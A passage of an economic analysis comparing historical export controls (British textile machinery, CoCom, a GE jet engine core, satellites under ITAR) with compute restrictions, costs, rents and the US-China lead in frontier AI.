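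The study also shows that chipmakers still commonly set prices with future costs in mind. If Taiwan's foundries, chiefly TSMC, ignored the savings from experience, their prices would typically be about 9% higher. A cost test like the one the Commerce Department used in 1986 could penalise them for pricing this way.

Goldberg and colleagues suspect that knowledge spreads through designers who order from several foundries, toolmakers such as ASML that sell to all of them, licences and foreign investment. Firms can withhold these things, so the spread of learning is "neither automatic nor inevitable", and Irwin and Klenow's fractions are not fixed. A government that restricts chipmaking tools, licences and technical help may lower them, although it cannot take back what a rival has already learned. These estimates are for chipmaking, and knowledge may spread between AI developers at a quite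 different rate.

Some historical evidence suggests that withholding knowledge can work. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, and they think this helps explain why China has struggled to reach the frontier despite policies much like those of South Korea and Taiwan. But a refusal by one leader may achieve little if another is willing to share. Japanese firms feared future competition and shared much less technology with Korean firms than American firms did. Micron licensed some of its technology to Samsung in the early 1980s and filed a dumping complaint against it in 1992.

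## How rivals respond when a technology is denied to them

Micron could choose whether to license its memory technology to Samsung. Governments sometimes take that choice away from firms by banning exports, as Britain did with textile machinery and the United States later did with computers, a jet engine and satellites. The countries they shut out bought the technology elsewhere, hired people who knew how to make it, copied it or stole it.

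### Britain's ban on exporting machinery

For several decades in the eighteenth century, John Holker, who came from near Manchester, helped the French government obtain English tools and samples and lure experienced workmen to France. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how Parliament responded with laws that banned exports of essential tools and machines and restricted skilled workers' travel abroad. Parliament passed ten major laws of this kind between 1695 and 1799, and those covering cotton machinery date from 1774.

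Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery relied on foreign cloth makers having no other source of machines, which was true at first. But a skilled mechanic could build the machines abroad. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed for the United States in 1789 and had a spinning mill running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790, about 20 years after Richard Arkwright patented the machinery. William Cockerill, another emigrant, was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by about 1800.

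Foreign tariffs gave workers another reason to leave. Hundreds of lacemakers from the English East Midlands settled in northern France after 1815, mostly around Calais, and took the new bobbin-net technology with them. Bensimon (2019) explains in *The emigration of British lacemakers to continental Europe (1816–1860s)* that moving let them sell to French customers without paying duties or smugglers.

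Jeremy's *Damming the Flood* traces Britain's restrictions on emigrating mechanics and exported machinery through the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated them, and finds that they became contradictory and unenforceable. From 1824 mechanics could legally emigrate, but the machines they knew how to build still needed an export licence. Parliament repealed the ban on machinery exports in 1843.

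British machine makers lost legal foreign orders because of the ban on machinery exports. They campaigned against it, while many cotton manufacturers wanted to keep it. Their interests conflicted much as those of Nvidia and American model developers do now. Foreign spinners probably paid more for worse machines while the ban lasted, but the United States, France and Belgium had cotton industries competing with Britain's long before it ended in 1843.

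### The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc

From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. They withheld weapons technology and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, from the Soviet Union and its allies. The restricted goods included computers, software, telecommunications equipment and machine tools. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and a member could ask the others for permission to sell a restricted item that it considered militarily unimportant.

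*Hard Then, Harder Now*, a comparison of CoCom with today's controls on China, argues that the embargo worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the lists of controlled goods were narrow. During the détente of the 1970s, members asked for thousands of exceptions a year. Under one exception, the American company Bryant Grinder sold the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped Soviet engineers improve missile guidance.

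The Soviet government also stole technology on a large scale. The KGB set up Directorate T in 1963 to acquire Western equipment, and about 1,000 of its agents were working on this by the early 1980s. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands.

### The Soviet computing lag

Despite this effort, Soviet computing stayed well behind. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated the American lead mainly by comparing when each country first delivered equivalent products.

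| Technology | American lead |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Mainframe computers | 7–8 years |
| Large software systems | 5–10 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 years |

These leads would have been longer if they had accounted for quantity and quality, by about four years for mainframes. The CIA also concluded with reasonable confidence that the lag had prevented, delayed or weakened military systems that needed very fast computers. It considered the effect serious for missile defence and for real-time command and control. This outcome is close to success for an embargo meant to keep a rival from building such systems.

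There is good evidence that the embargo caused part of the Soviet lag. An earlier CIA report found that export controls had so far kept the Soviet Union from acquiring the technology for mass-producing integrated circuits, which its computer industry badly needed. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Philip Hanson concluded, in a study that *Hard Then, Harder Now* calls authoritative, that the embargo "probably" was an important constraint on Soviet military development.

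The leaks also suggest that denial mattered. Using documents from a defector in Directorate T, the Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. If that is right, withholding the technology had preserved about six years of the lead. But the Pentagon wanted stricter controls, which gave it a reason to overstate the effect, and some of the Soviet progress may have been home-grown.

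The embargo may have done further damage by slowing Soviet chipmakers' learning. Firms outside the Communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. If unit costs fall by 20% with each doubling of experience, the average that Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips, a producer with a hundredth of the leaders' experience has unit costs about 4.4 times as high as theirs. The embargo also cut Soviet factories off from much of what Western and Japanese chipmakers learned from each other.

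The case against the embargo is that Soviet industry would have lagged without it. The CIA's 1985 report lists nine reasons for the lag, and export controls are not among them. Central planning could not adjust quickly when a design changed, secrecy kept engineers from learning about each other's work, and managers judged on output quotas had little reason to risk a new product. Officials also worried that widespread computers would loosen their control of information.

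Soviet factories often did badly with technology they were allowed to buy. In December 1976 a Japanese firm handed over a complete factory in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, an early kind of computer memory, with enough documentation to build more. The factory could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, under 5% of capacity, because Soviet metals were too poor. The Japanese firm itself stopped making plated-wire memory in 1976.

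Copying also tied Soviet computing to an old IBM design. The Soviet bloc modelled its main line of computers, Ryad, on IBM's System/360 to save time and money, but the programme fell at least three years behind schedule, according to a report in the National Security Archive's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*. Another CIA report predicted that the Soviet lag, about seven years in the mid-1970s, would grow because new machines had to stay compatible with the IBM design.

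Cappiello (2010) connects the two explanations, arguing that Soviet technology policy changed in response to Western controls and that the two sides' policies together widened the gap far more than anyone had expected. If so, it makes little sense to ask what share of the lag the embargo caused, because it did more harm to an economy that was already bad at replacing what it lost. The best guess is that the embargo added a few years to the lag.

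Despite those years, the Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival. The CIA thought the Soviets had enough computers for their most important projects, and Soviet designers found ways around unreliable parts. Soviet long-range missiles carried three computers instead of the one used in American missiles. Individual computers failed in flight tests, but no test mission had failed because of them.

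A National Academy of Sciences study estimated that strict export controls cost American firms $9.3 billion in sales and the country 188,000 jobs in 1985, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. If a fifth of those sales was rent, the loss of national income was about $1.9 billion. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of export controls, denounced the study. A 1985 Pentagon estimate, quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest*, held that Soviet use of Western technology cost Western defence budgets $20 billion to $50 billion a year. The two estimates measure different things, and both came from people with a stake in the answer.

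### A jet engine core, refused and then licensed

In 1972, Washington treated France, an American ally, as a technological rival. General Electric (GE) and SNECMA, France's state-owned engine maker, wanted to develop an airliner engine together. GE would supply the core, the hottest and most demanding part, from the engine it was building for the B-1 bomber. The Nixon administration refused, on national security grounds, to license the export.

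France had other options, though none was ideal. Hartmann's *Snecma* counts France among only four countries that had the technology for high-thrust jet engines in 1965, with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. SNECMA had talked to Rolls-Royce and Pratt & Whitney, with little result, before it approached GE. It therefore kept pressing for the GE core, and President Pompidou put the licence on the agenda for his talks with Nixon in Iceland, according to GE's own account, *'Bowled Over With A Feather'* (Kennedy 2019).

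GE offered a compromise in early 1973. It would export the core in late 1974 instead of 1973, take charge of fitting the engine together and keep the most sensitive testing in the United States. It also offered the government a royalty of $20,000 an engine.

In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for International Economic Affairs (Flanigan)*, Flanigan told Nixon that the engine would cost about $350 million to develop and that neither GE nor Pratt & Whitney was willing to pay for such a project alone. He added that American participation would "tend to forestall the formation of an all-European engine consortium". This is the same reasoning as in Rodrik and Yoon's model, where a supplier sells so that the buyer will not develop its own input. Flanigan conceded that the deal would make SNECMA a stronger competitor in the long run. The Defense Department preferred to refuse the deal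 and keep pressing for an all-American engine.

Nixon approved the licence in June 1973, days after the Iceland talks. He required an agreement to protect the technology and an understanding that France would not seek new European tariffs on American aircraft. Washington obtained a royalty, better security and a trade concession in return for lifting a refusal that had lasted about a year.

In his memorandum, Flanigan expected the royalty to raise about $80 million, which implies sales of 4,000 engines. GE and SNECMA founded their joint company, CFM International, in 1974. A 1976 White House memorandum in the Ford Library shows that Pratt & Whitney soon wanted a foreign partnership for a similar engine. CFM received its first order in 1979. By 2019 its orders and deliveries were approaching 35,000 engines, and the two parents split the revenue equally.

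GE's later success does not show whether a firm refusal would have worked. France might have spent years on a worse engine, or Rolls-Royce might have taken GE's place. But a permanent refusal would have cost GE half of what became an enormous business, and the government would have had to accept that loss.

### American satellites under arms-export rules

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite, Intelsat 708, crashed just after launch. Engineers from two American satellite makers, Loral and Hughes, helped review the failure, and the Defense Department concluded that they had very likely led China to the true cause. Rockets and ballistic missiles have much in common, so Congress moved commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's stricter rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations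 (ITAR). The change took effect in March 1999 and lasted until November 2014.

Under ITAR, a satellite maker needed approval at almost every stage of a foreign sale, including marketing. The government denied fewer than 1% of applications between 2003 and 2006, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), but the average wait for one common kind of approval grew to more than three months.

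Chinese satellite operators responded by buying from Europe. According to The Space Review, none had chosen a satellite subject to American controls since the controls changed. In 2002 the French maker Alcatel began marketing satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no parts covered by American arms export rules. Alcatel's share of the world market rose from about 10% in 1998 to more than 20% in 2004, according to Via Satellite's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006).

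The American share of world satellite-making revenue fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 52% in 1999–2001 and 42% in 2002–06. Industry groups blamed ITAR. The Aerospace Industries Association put the lost revenue at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year, according to Breaking Defense. That is roughly the value of the whole fall in market share, since 21 percentage points of a $10 billion market is $2.1 billion.

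Companies' own reports imply a much smaller effect. In the Air Force survey, they attributed $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales over four years to ITAR, or about $590 million a year. That is a little over a quarter of the value of the lost share, even though it includes products other than satellites. But the companies could not count customers who never asked for a quote, so the true loss may have been larger.

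In *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (2020), Hoffner disputes that ITAR caused much of the decline. The telecoms bust of the early 2000s bankrupted some of the American industry's largest customers. The statistics also count a satellite's price in its launch year, at least three years after the order, so most of the revenue for 1999–2001 came from orders placed before the rule changed. By 2013, with ITAR still in force, the American share had risen to 69%. Two years earlier, the trade lobbyist William Reinsch had said that "this is market share that is permanently lost" (Via Satellite, *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry*, 2011).

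The size of the loss also depends on which satellites are counted. In the late 1990s American firms launched large groups of small satellites for the phone companies Iridium and Globalstar, which temporarily raised their share of launches. Among large communications satellites in high, geosynchronous orbits, the American share fell from 72% in 1994–98 to 62% in 2002–06, about half as much as the American share of revenue fell. The evidence is consistent with a real but moderate loss, most of it probably in the years just after the change.

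European satellite makers remained dependent on American suppliers. The State Department found that the best-selling "ITAR-free" model, the Spacebus 4000, contained American parts whose makers had failed to obtain licences. By 2013 its manufacturer had given up the whole line. American controls on components thus eventually ended the alternative that American controls on satellites had encouraged. By then China's own space industry had advanced rapidly, and Hoffner thinks it would have done so whatever the United States did.

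### What separates delay from failure

The four cases differ most in who else could supply the technology and in how it travelled.

| Case | Other suppliers | Did they join? | Where the knowledge sat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile machinery | None at first | – | In skilled workers | Working copies abroad within about 20 years |
| Computers and chips | Western Europe, Japan | Yes, with many exceptions | In factories and their supply chains | Probably a few extra years of Soviet lag |
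| GE engine core | Britain | Washington did not ask | In the core and GE's engineers | Licence after about a year |
| Satellites | Mainly Europe | No | In makers on both sides of the Atlantic | China bought European |

When an embargo depends on several suppliers, each has a reason to cheat. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese firm, at first refused to sell the Soviet Union advanced milling machines. It changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar ones, because refusing no longer protected anyone and only lost it the order. It and Kongsberg, a Norwegian firm, then supplied machines that a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers.

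Governments reasoned the same way. In 1972 Britain and France wanted to export integrated-circuit technology to Poland, according to Samuels's *Memorandum From the Acting Chairman of the National Security Council Under Secretaries*. The next year Britain's ambassador warned Kissinger that Britain might sell Rolls-Royce's Spey jet engines to China even if CoCom refused approval, according to the notes to Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President’s National Security Adviser (Kissinger) to President Nixon*. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, the study Perle attacked, still supported national security controls, provided that countries applied them together.

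In the chip-margin example, a cheap substitute removed most of the case for a ban. An ally that breaks with the ban and sells the rival a substitute can therefore make a profitable ban costly, even if the rival makes no progress of its own.

Machines and documents are easier to stop at a border than people, but they carry less of the knowledge. British mechanics brought the skill to build, adjust and repair a machine with local materials. The Yerevan factory had the machines and the documents but still made almost nothing. The Soviet Union could steal designs far more easily than it could hire experienced Western engineers, so it was in a worse position than France or the United States around 1800.

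The CIA estimated that Soviet engineers would need one to four years to work out how to reproduce an American microprocessor, whereas a novice could copy a program at once. A country that withholds hardware but lets its software circulate therefore delays its rival only in hardware.

The faster a technology improves, the further behind each year of delay leaves a rival. Memory chips quadrupled in capacity about every three years, so the best Soviet chips, which lagged by three to five years, had between a quarter and a tenth of the capacity of the best American ones. If a technology's performance doubles only every 20 years, a five-year lag leaves the follower's performance about 16% below the leader's.

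Fast progress makes old controls pointless. In the 1980s the Pentagon still wanted to restrict personal computers that, as *The Economist* noted, anyone could buy in "a thousand different places". Governments have to update controls as the technology advances, and the allies have to agree again to each revision.

A rival's ability to use the technology it obtains may matter as much as anything the leader does. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that Chinese firms, unlike Soviet ones, are absorbing banned technologies and improving on them. If so, controls as tight as CoCom's would delay China less than CoCom delayed the Soviet Union.

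## Scale economies and profits in frontier AI

A compute restriction that delays a rival by several years raises national income only if home firms earn rents in the meantime. Frontier AI has the large fixed costs that strategic trade theory requires, but the rents are harder to identify. In 2026, most of the measurable rents went to a chipmaker rather than to AI developers.

### What it costs to build and run a leading model

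Anthropic first disclosed its finances in detail on 26 October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for a planned public share sale. In the first half of the year it earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of that compute went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

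The table lists these figures alongside 2025 figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch took its Anthropic numbers from press reports. Its numbers for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from documents the companies published when they sold shares in January 2026.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, Jan–Jun 2026 | MiniMax, Jan–Sep 2025 | Z.ai, Jan–Jun 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
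| Revenue | $4.5bn | $16.3bn | $53m | $27m |
| Operating costs | $9.7bn | $17.0bn | $314m | $312m |
| Share for research and training compute | 42% | about 35% | 45% | 59% |
| Share for serving users | 28% | under 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Share for staff and everything else | 30% | 47% | 43% | 38% |

The 2026 column assumes that all compute not used to serve customers went to research. Staff alone accounted for 15% of MiniMax's costs and 23% of Z.ai's.

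Research compute is a fixed cost, because a developer pays for it once however many customers use the result. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs for the models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A rival that learned which experiments had worked could skip much of that spending.

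OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 (Zitron, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, 2026). Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025 (TechSpot, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, 2026). Close to half of the spending went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*).

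### Why an extra user is not free

Ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy, but every answer from an AI model uses processor time. The table shows how this affects economies of scale for a hypothetical developer that spends $10 billion a year on research, training and staff, plus $100 a year on compute for each user. The last column shows a software firm with the same fixed cost that spends only $2 on each user.

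| Users | Fixed cost per user | Average cost, AI developer | Average cost, software firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $1,000 | $1,100 | $1,002 |
| 50 million | $200 | $300 | $202 |
| 200 million | $50 | $150 | $52 |
| 1 billion | $10 | $110 | $12 |

Growing from 50 million to 200 million users halves the AI developer's average cost. Growing from 200 million to a billion lowers it by only 27%, while the same growth lowers the software firm's average cost by 77%. A small AI developer is therefore at a serious disadvantage, but a mid-sized one can come fairly close to the leader's average cost.

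Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI kept about 30% of GPT-5's revenue after paying for compute, which is low for software. Anthropic's margin seems to have improved quickly. Epoch's figures show Anthropic spending 60% of its revenue on serving users in 2025, while the 2026 filing implies less than 20%. Some of the apparent improvement may come from comparing press reports with formal accounts.

Better chips lower the cost of serving AI models, but costs fall more slowly than the chips' headline speeds rise. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI, doubled every 1.43 years, while their prices doubled about every five, so arithmetic per dollar grew roughly 40% a year. Memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can generate responses, doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so bandwidth per dollar grew about 7%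 a year.

### Firms, revenue and prices

Epoch AI counted five developers at the frontier of compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. All five belong to American companies.

Revenue is more concentrated than compute. Anthropic and OpenAI take 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, according to The Decoder's summary of an analysis by The Information. Epoch AI puts their combined annualised revenue at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and it can be unreliable. In October OpenAI reported about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

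Google is harder to assess. Epoch AI has estimated its model revenue by comparing Gemini's web and app traffic with that of ChatGPT and Claude, but this method can't measure what Gemini adds to Google's search business.

China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do (Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*). Chinese models do much better on usage. According to figures cited by the asset manager Evli, their share of OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models, rose from about 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later. Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover* points out that direct consumer traffic to chatbots such as ChatGPT is far larger than OpenRouter's, and that Anthropic and OpenAI still collect most of the revenue because they charge a premium and sell directly to businesses.

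The price of a given level of AI ability falls very fast. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the lowest price of models that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard test of knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens (words or parts of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Chips improved far too slowly to explain this, so most of the drop must have come from smaller, more efficient models and thinner margins. Customers kept most of the benefit. To keep charging a premium, a developer has to keep releasing better models.

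### Where the profits fall

Nvidia earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, with about 93% of that revenue from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The table compares Nvidia with the two largest independent model developers.

| Company and quarter | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
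| Nvidia, to 25 October | $115.8bn | $65.3bn net profit |
| Anthropic, July–September | $16.8bn | about $1.8bn adjusted operating profit |
| OpenAI, July–September | about $10bn | $10.9bn operating loss |

Anthropic's figures come from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's adjusted profit excludes share-based pay, and Nvidia earned the same amount in about two and a half days.

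With every cost included, Anthropic probably still loses money. Financial Times figures put its quarterly operating loss at $567 million and OpenAI's at $13.5 billion, which is more than the loss in the table (Dina 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). Anthropic's adjusted margin rose from −13% in the first quarter to 19% in the second, then slipped to 11% in the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). MiniMax and Z.ai do not expect to make a profit for the foreseeable future (Epoch AI, *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*).

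Data centre owners have had mixed results. SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company in October, thanks to its AI business (Parekh 2026, *Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX’s AI Profit*). But in June Epoch AI found that five of the largest owners, including Microsoft and Amazon, were on course to spend more on equipment and buildings than their operations brought in. Epoch also found that memory had grown from 52% to 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components since early 2024. South Korean firms make most of that memory, so some of the money spent on American chips goes abroad.

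### Giving up chip profits for model profits

When Washington blocks a chip sale, Nvidia loses a profit it would have booked within months, unless it can sell the chip to someone else. American developers may gain, but only later and only if the control works.

A control that costs Nvidia $10 billion this year has to bring American developers an extra $16 billion five years from now to break even, if the country could otherwise have earned 10% a year on the money. If the control has only a one-in-four chance of working, the gain from success has to be about $64 billion, roughly nine times what Anthropic would earn in a year at its latest adjusted rate.

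Investors, however, expect profits far above today's. Press reports before Anthropic's share sale put its target valuation between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, according to Nolan. A control that raised the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 0.7% would cover the $10 billion. That gain needs no further discount for delay or risk, because the share price already reflects both.

That argument depends on the valuation being accurate. When investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion earlier in the year, PitchBook (2026) calculated that this valuation required $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 and gross margins of 40% to 50%. If margins were below 35%, the company would be worth 70% to 81% less. A share price also reflects profits from American customers, which transfer income within the country without adding to national income.

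### Monopoly, oligopoly or price war

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two. In the example, one developer could serve a billion users for $110 billion, while two would need $120 billion, or 9% more, because the second would repeat the $10 billion of research. Duplicating the software firm's fixed cost would raise the total cost by 83%. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly.

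So far the largest firm has not widened its lead over its rivals. Epoch AI judged that Anthropic almost certainly had far less compute than OpenAI in 2025, but Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI in revenue, largely through its coding tools.

A stable oligopoly has better theoretical support. In *Natural Oligopolies* (1983), Avner Shaked and John Sutton showed that if higher quality mostly raises fixed costs, only a few firms can survive, however large the market grows. As the market grows, the leaders spend more on quality, and smaller firms can't afford to follow. If users in the example pay $240 a year, each contributes $140 after serving costs. A developer then needs about 71 million users to cover its $10 billion fixed cost, so a market of 500 million has room for seven developers. If competition to build the best model raises the fixed cost to $35 billion, each developer needs 250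 million users, and the market has room for two.

Spending has escalated in this way. Anthropic's compute bill grew from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year (Josh You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). But Shaked and Sutton's result doesn't hold if better models cost much more to serve, because cheaper models can then keep customers who don't need the best. The Chinese models' share of OpenRouter suggests this is happening.

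Compute contracts may also keep prices up. David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms which first commit to capacity and then compete on price can end up with the same prices and profits as if they had competed on quantity. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts Anthropic capacity contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of which the company cannot cancel. Developers have little reason to undercut each other while capacity is short, and the shortage may last for some time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold.

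If demand fell short, the same contracts could set off a price war. Serving a user on a chip that Anthropic has already paid for costs it almost nothing, so selling at almost any price would be better than leaving the chip idle. Data centres have a similar cost structure. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to run.

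Customers are also free to leave, as Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that applications on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once, which makes switching easy.

The evidence fits an oligopoly in the newest models and something close to a price war in older ones. A developer could earn rents on the newest models, but only while it stays ahead. Epoch AI takes the small lead of frontier models as a sign that no fixed level of ability would protect a developer for long.

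The five leading developers by compute are all American-owned. In the chip-margin example, competition among five home developers lowers the break-even margin for a complete cut-off from $25 to about $15.50.

### Gains from using AI

Many economists would object that developers' profits are a small part of what a country gains from AI. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, with most of the rest going to customers. If AI followed that pattern, $10 billion of profit for developers would come with about $445 billion of gains for everyone else. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding similarly argues that the countries that gained the most power from past industrial revolutions were those that spread new general-purpose technologies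 most widely through their economies, whether or not they led in inventing them.

If a country gains from AI mainly by using it, there is a weaker case that restricting a rival's compute raises national income. An American hospital or bank that uses AI well gains whether or not its Chinese counterparts have it too. Restrictions would also hurt some American users, because weaker Chinese developers would offer fewer cheap open-weight models, and less competition would let American developers charge more.

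Defenders of controls can reply that denying chips slows the use of AI across China's economy. They are probably right that ordinary use would suffer, since Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute does not go to frontier developers. But in standard trade theory, slower Chinese progress raises American income only if that progress would have lowered the prices of American exports.

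## How long a lead in frontier AI lasts

Developers earn a premium on their newest models and little on older ones, so the rent from a lead depends on how long a rival takes to match it. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and, while nothing else is as good, earns $1 billion a month after the cost of serving customers. If a rival catches up after eight months and competition then removes the premium, the developer makes a profit of $5 billion. If the rival catches up after four months, the profit is $1 billion, and after three months the developer breaks even.

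If a developer releases one such model every six months, each extra month of lead is worth $2 billion a year. Even if all the customers were foreign, a chip control that cost the home country $10 billion a year would have to add five months to the lead to break even. It would also have to hold back whichever rival was about to catch up, and that rival is often American. Epoch AI combines scores on dozens of benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o1 took the top place on it in December 2024, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 three and a half months later, and OpenAI's o3 passed Gemini after another 16 days.

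### The gap between American and Chinese models

Every model that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 is American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average over that period.

The length of a gap in months depends on how it is measured, because developers release models only every few weeks or months. The pseudonymous writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three methods. Suppose a Chinese model scores 143 in June, and the best American score was 142 in December and 145 in March. The gap is six months counting from the December model, which the Chinese model beats, and three months counting from the March model, which beats the Chinese model. The third method draws a straight line between the two American scores, which reaches 143 in January and gives a gap of five months. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth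 trends, which resembles the third method.

Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, which gives a rough guide to the national gap because Chinese developers make the best open-weight models. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, note that the gap was three months in October 2025. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives the number of days until one Chinese open-weight model matched a closed American one.

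Other estimates give the gap as a percentage of the leader's score. Business Today (2026) reports the estimate from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, and ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports estimates from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm. The most recent estimate comes from *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper.

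| Comparison | Period | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models and the frontier | since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 index points | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and a closed American model | December 2026 | 93 days | EconoTimes |
| Best Chinese and American models | March 2026 | 2.7% | Business Today |
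| Best Chinese and American models | May and June 2026 | 9%, then 6% | ChinaTechNews |
| Best Chinese and American models | October 2026 | about 3% | China Daily |

Percentages can make a gap look smaller than it is. If the leader answers 97% of a test correctly and the follower 94%, the scores differ by about 3%, but the follower makes twice as many mistakes. The gap also depends on the task. On 23 July 2026, the day the 6% figure became public, British and American government testers published their results for Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while top American models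 averaged 76.2%.

Public scores also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's data include three from August, September and November 2026, and the last is well ahead of the best model Anthropic sells, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Chinese developers may hold models back too. Most of the evidence fits a gap of four to eight months in general ability between released models.

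### Published methods, staff moves and open weights

A rival can learn a lot just from seeing that something works. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and kept its training method private. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, with its weights and a paper explaining how to train it, so developers everywhere could use the method.

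Leading American developers now publish much less. When the independent evaluator METR studied Anthropic's research in 2026, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers" (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

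Employees take knowledge with them when they leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. California, where both companies are based, does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Most such moves are probably between American companies, so they narrow the gaps between those companies more than they help Chinese ones.

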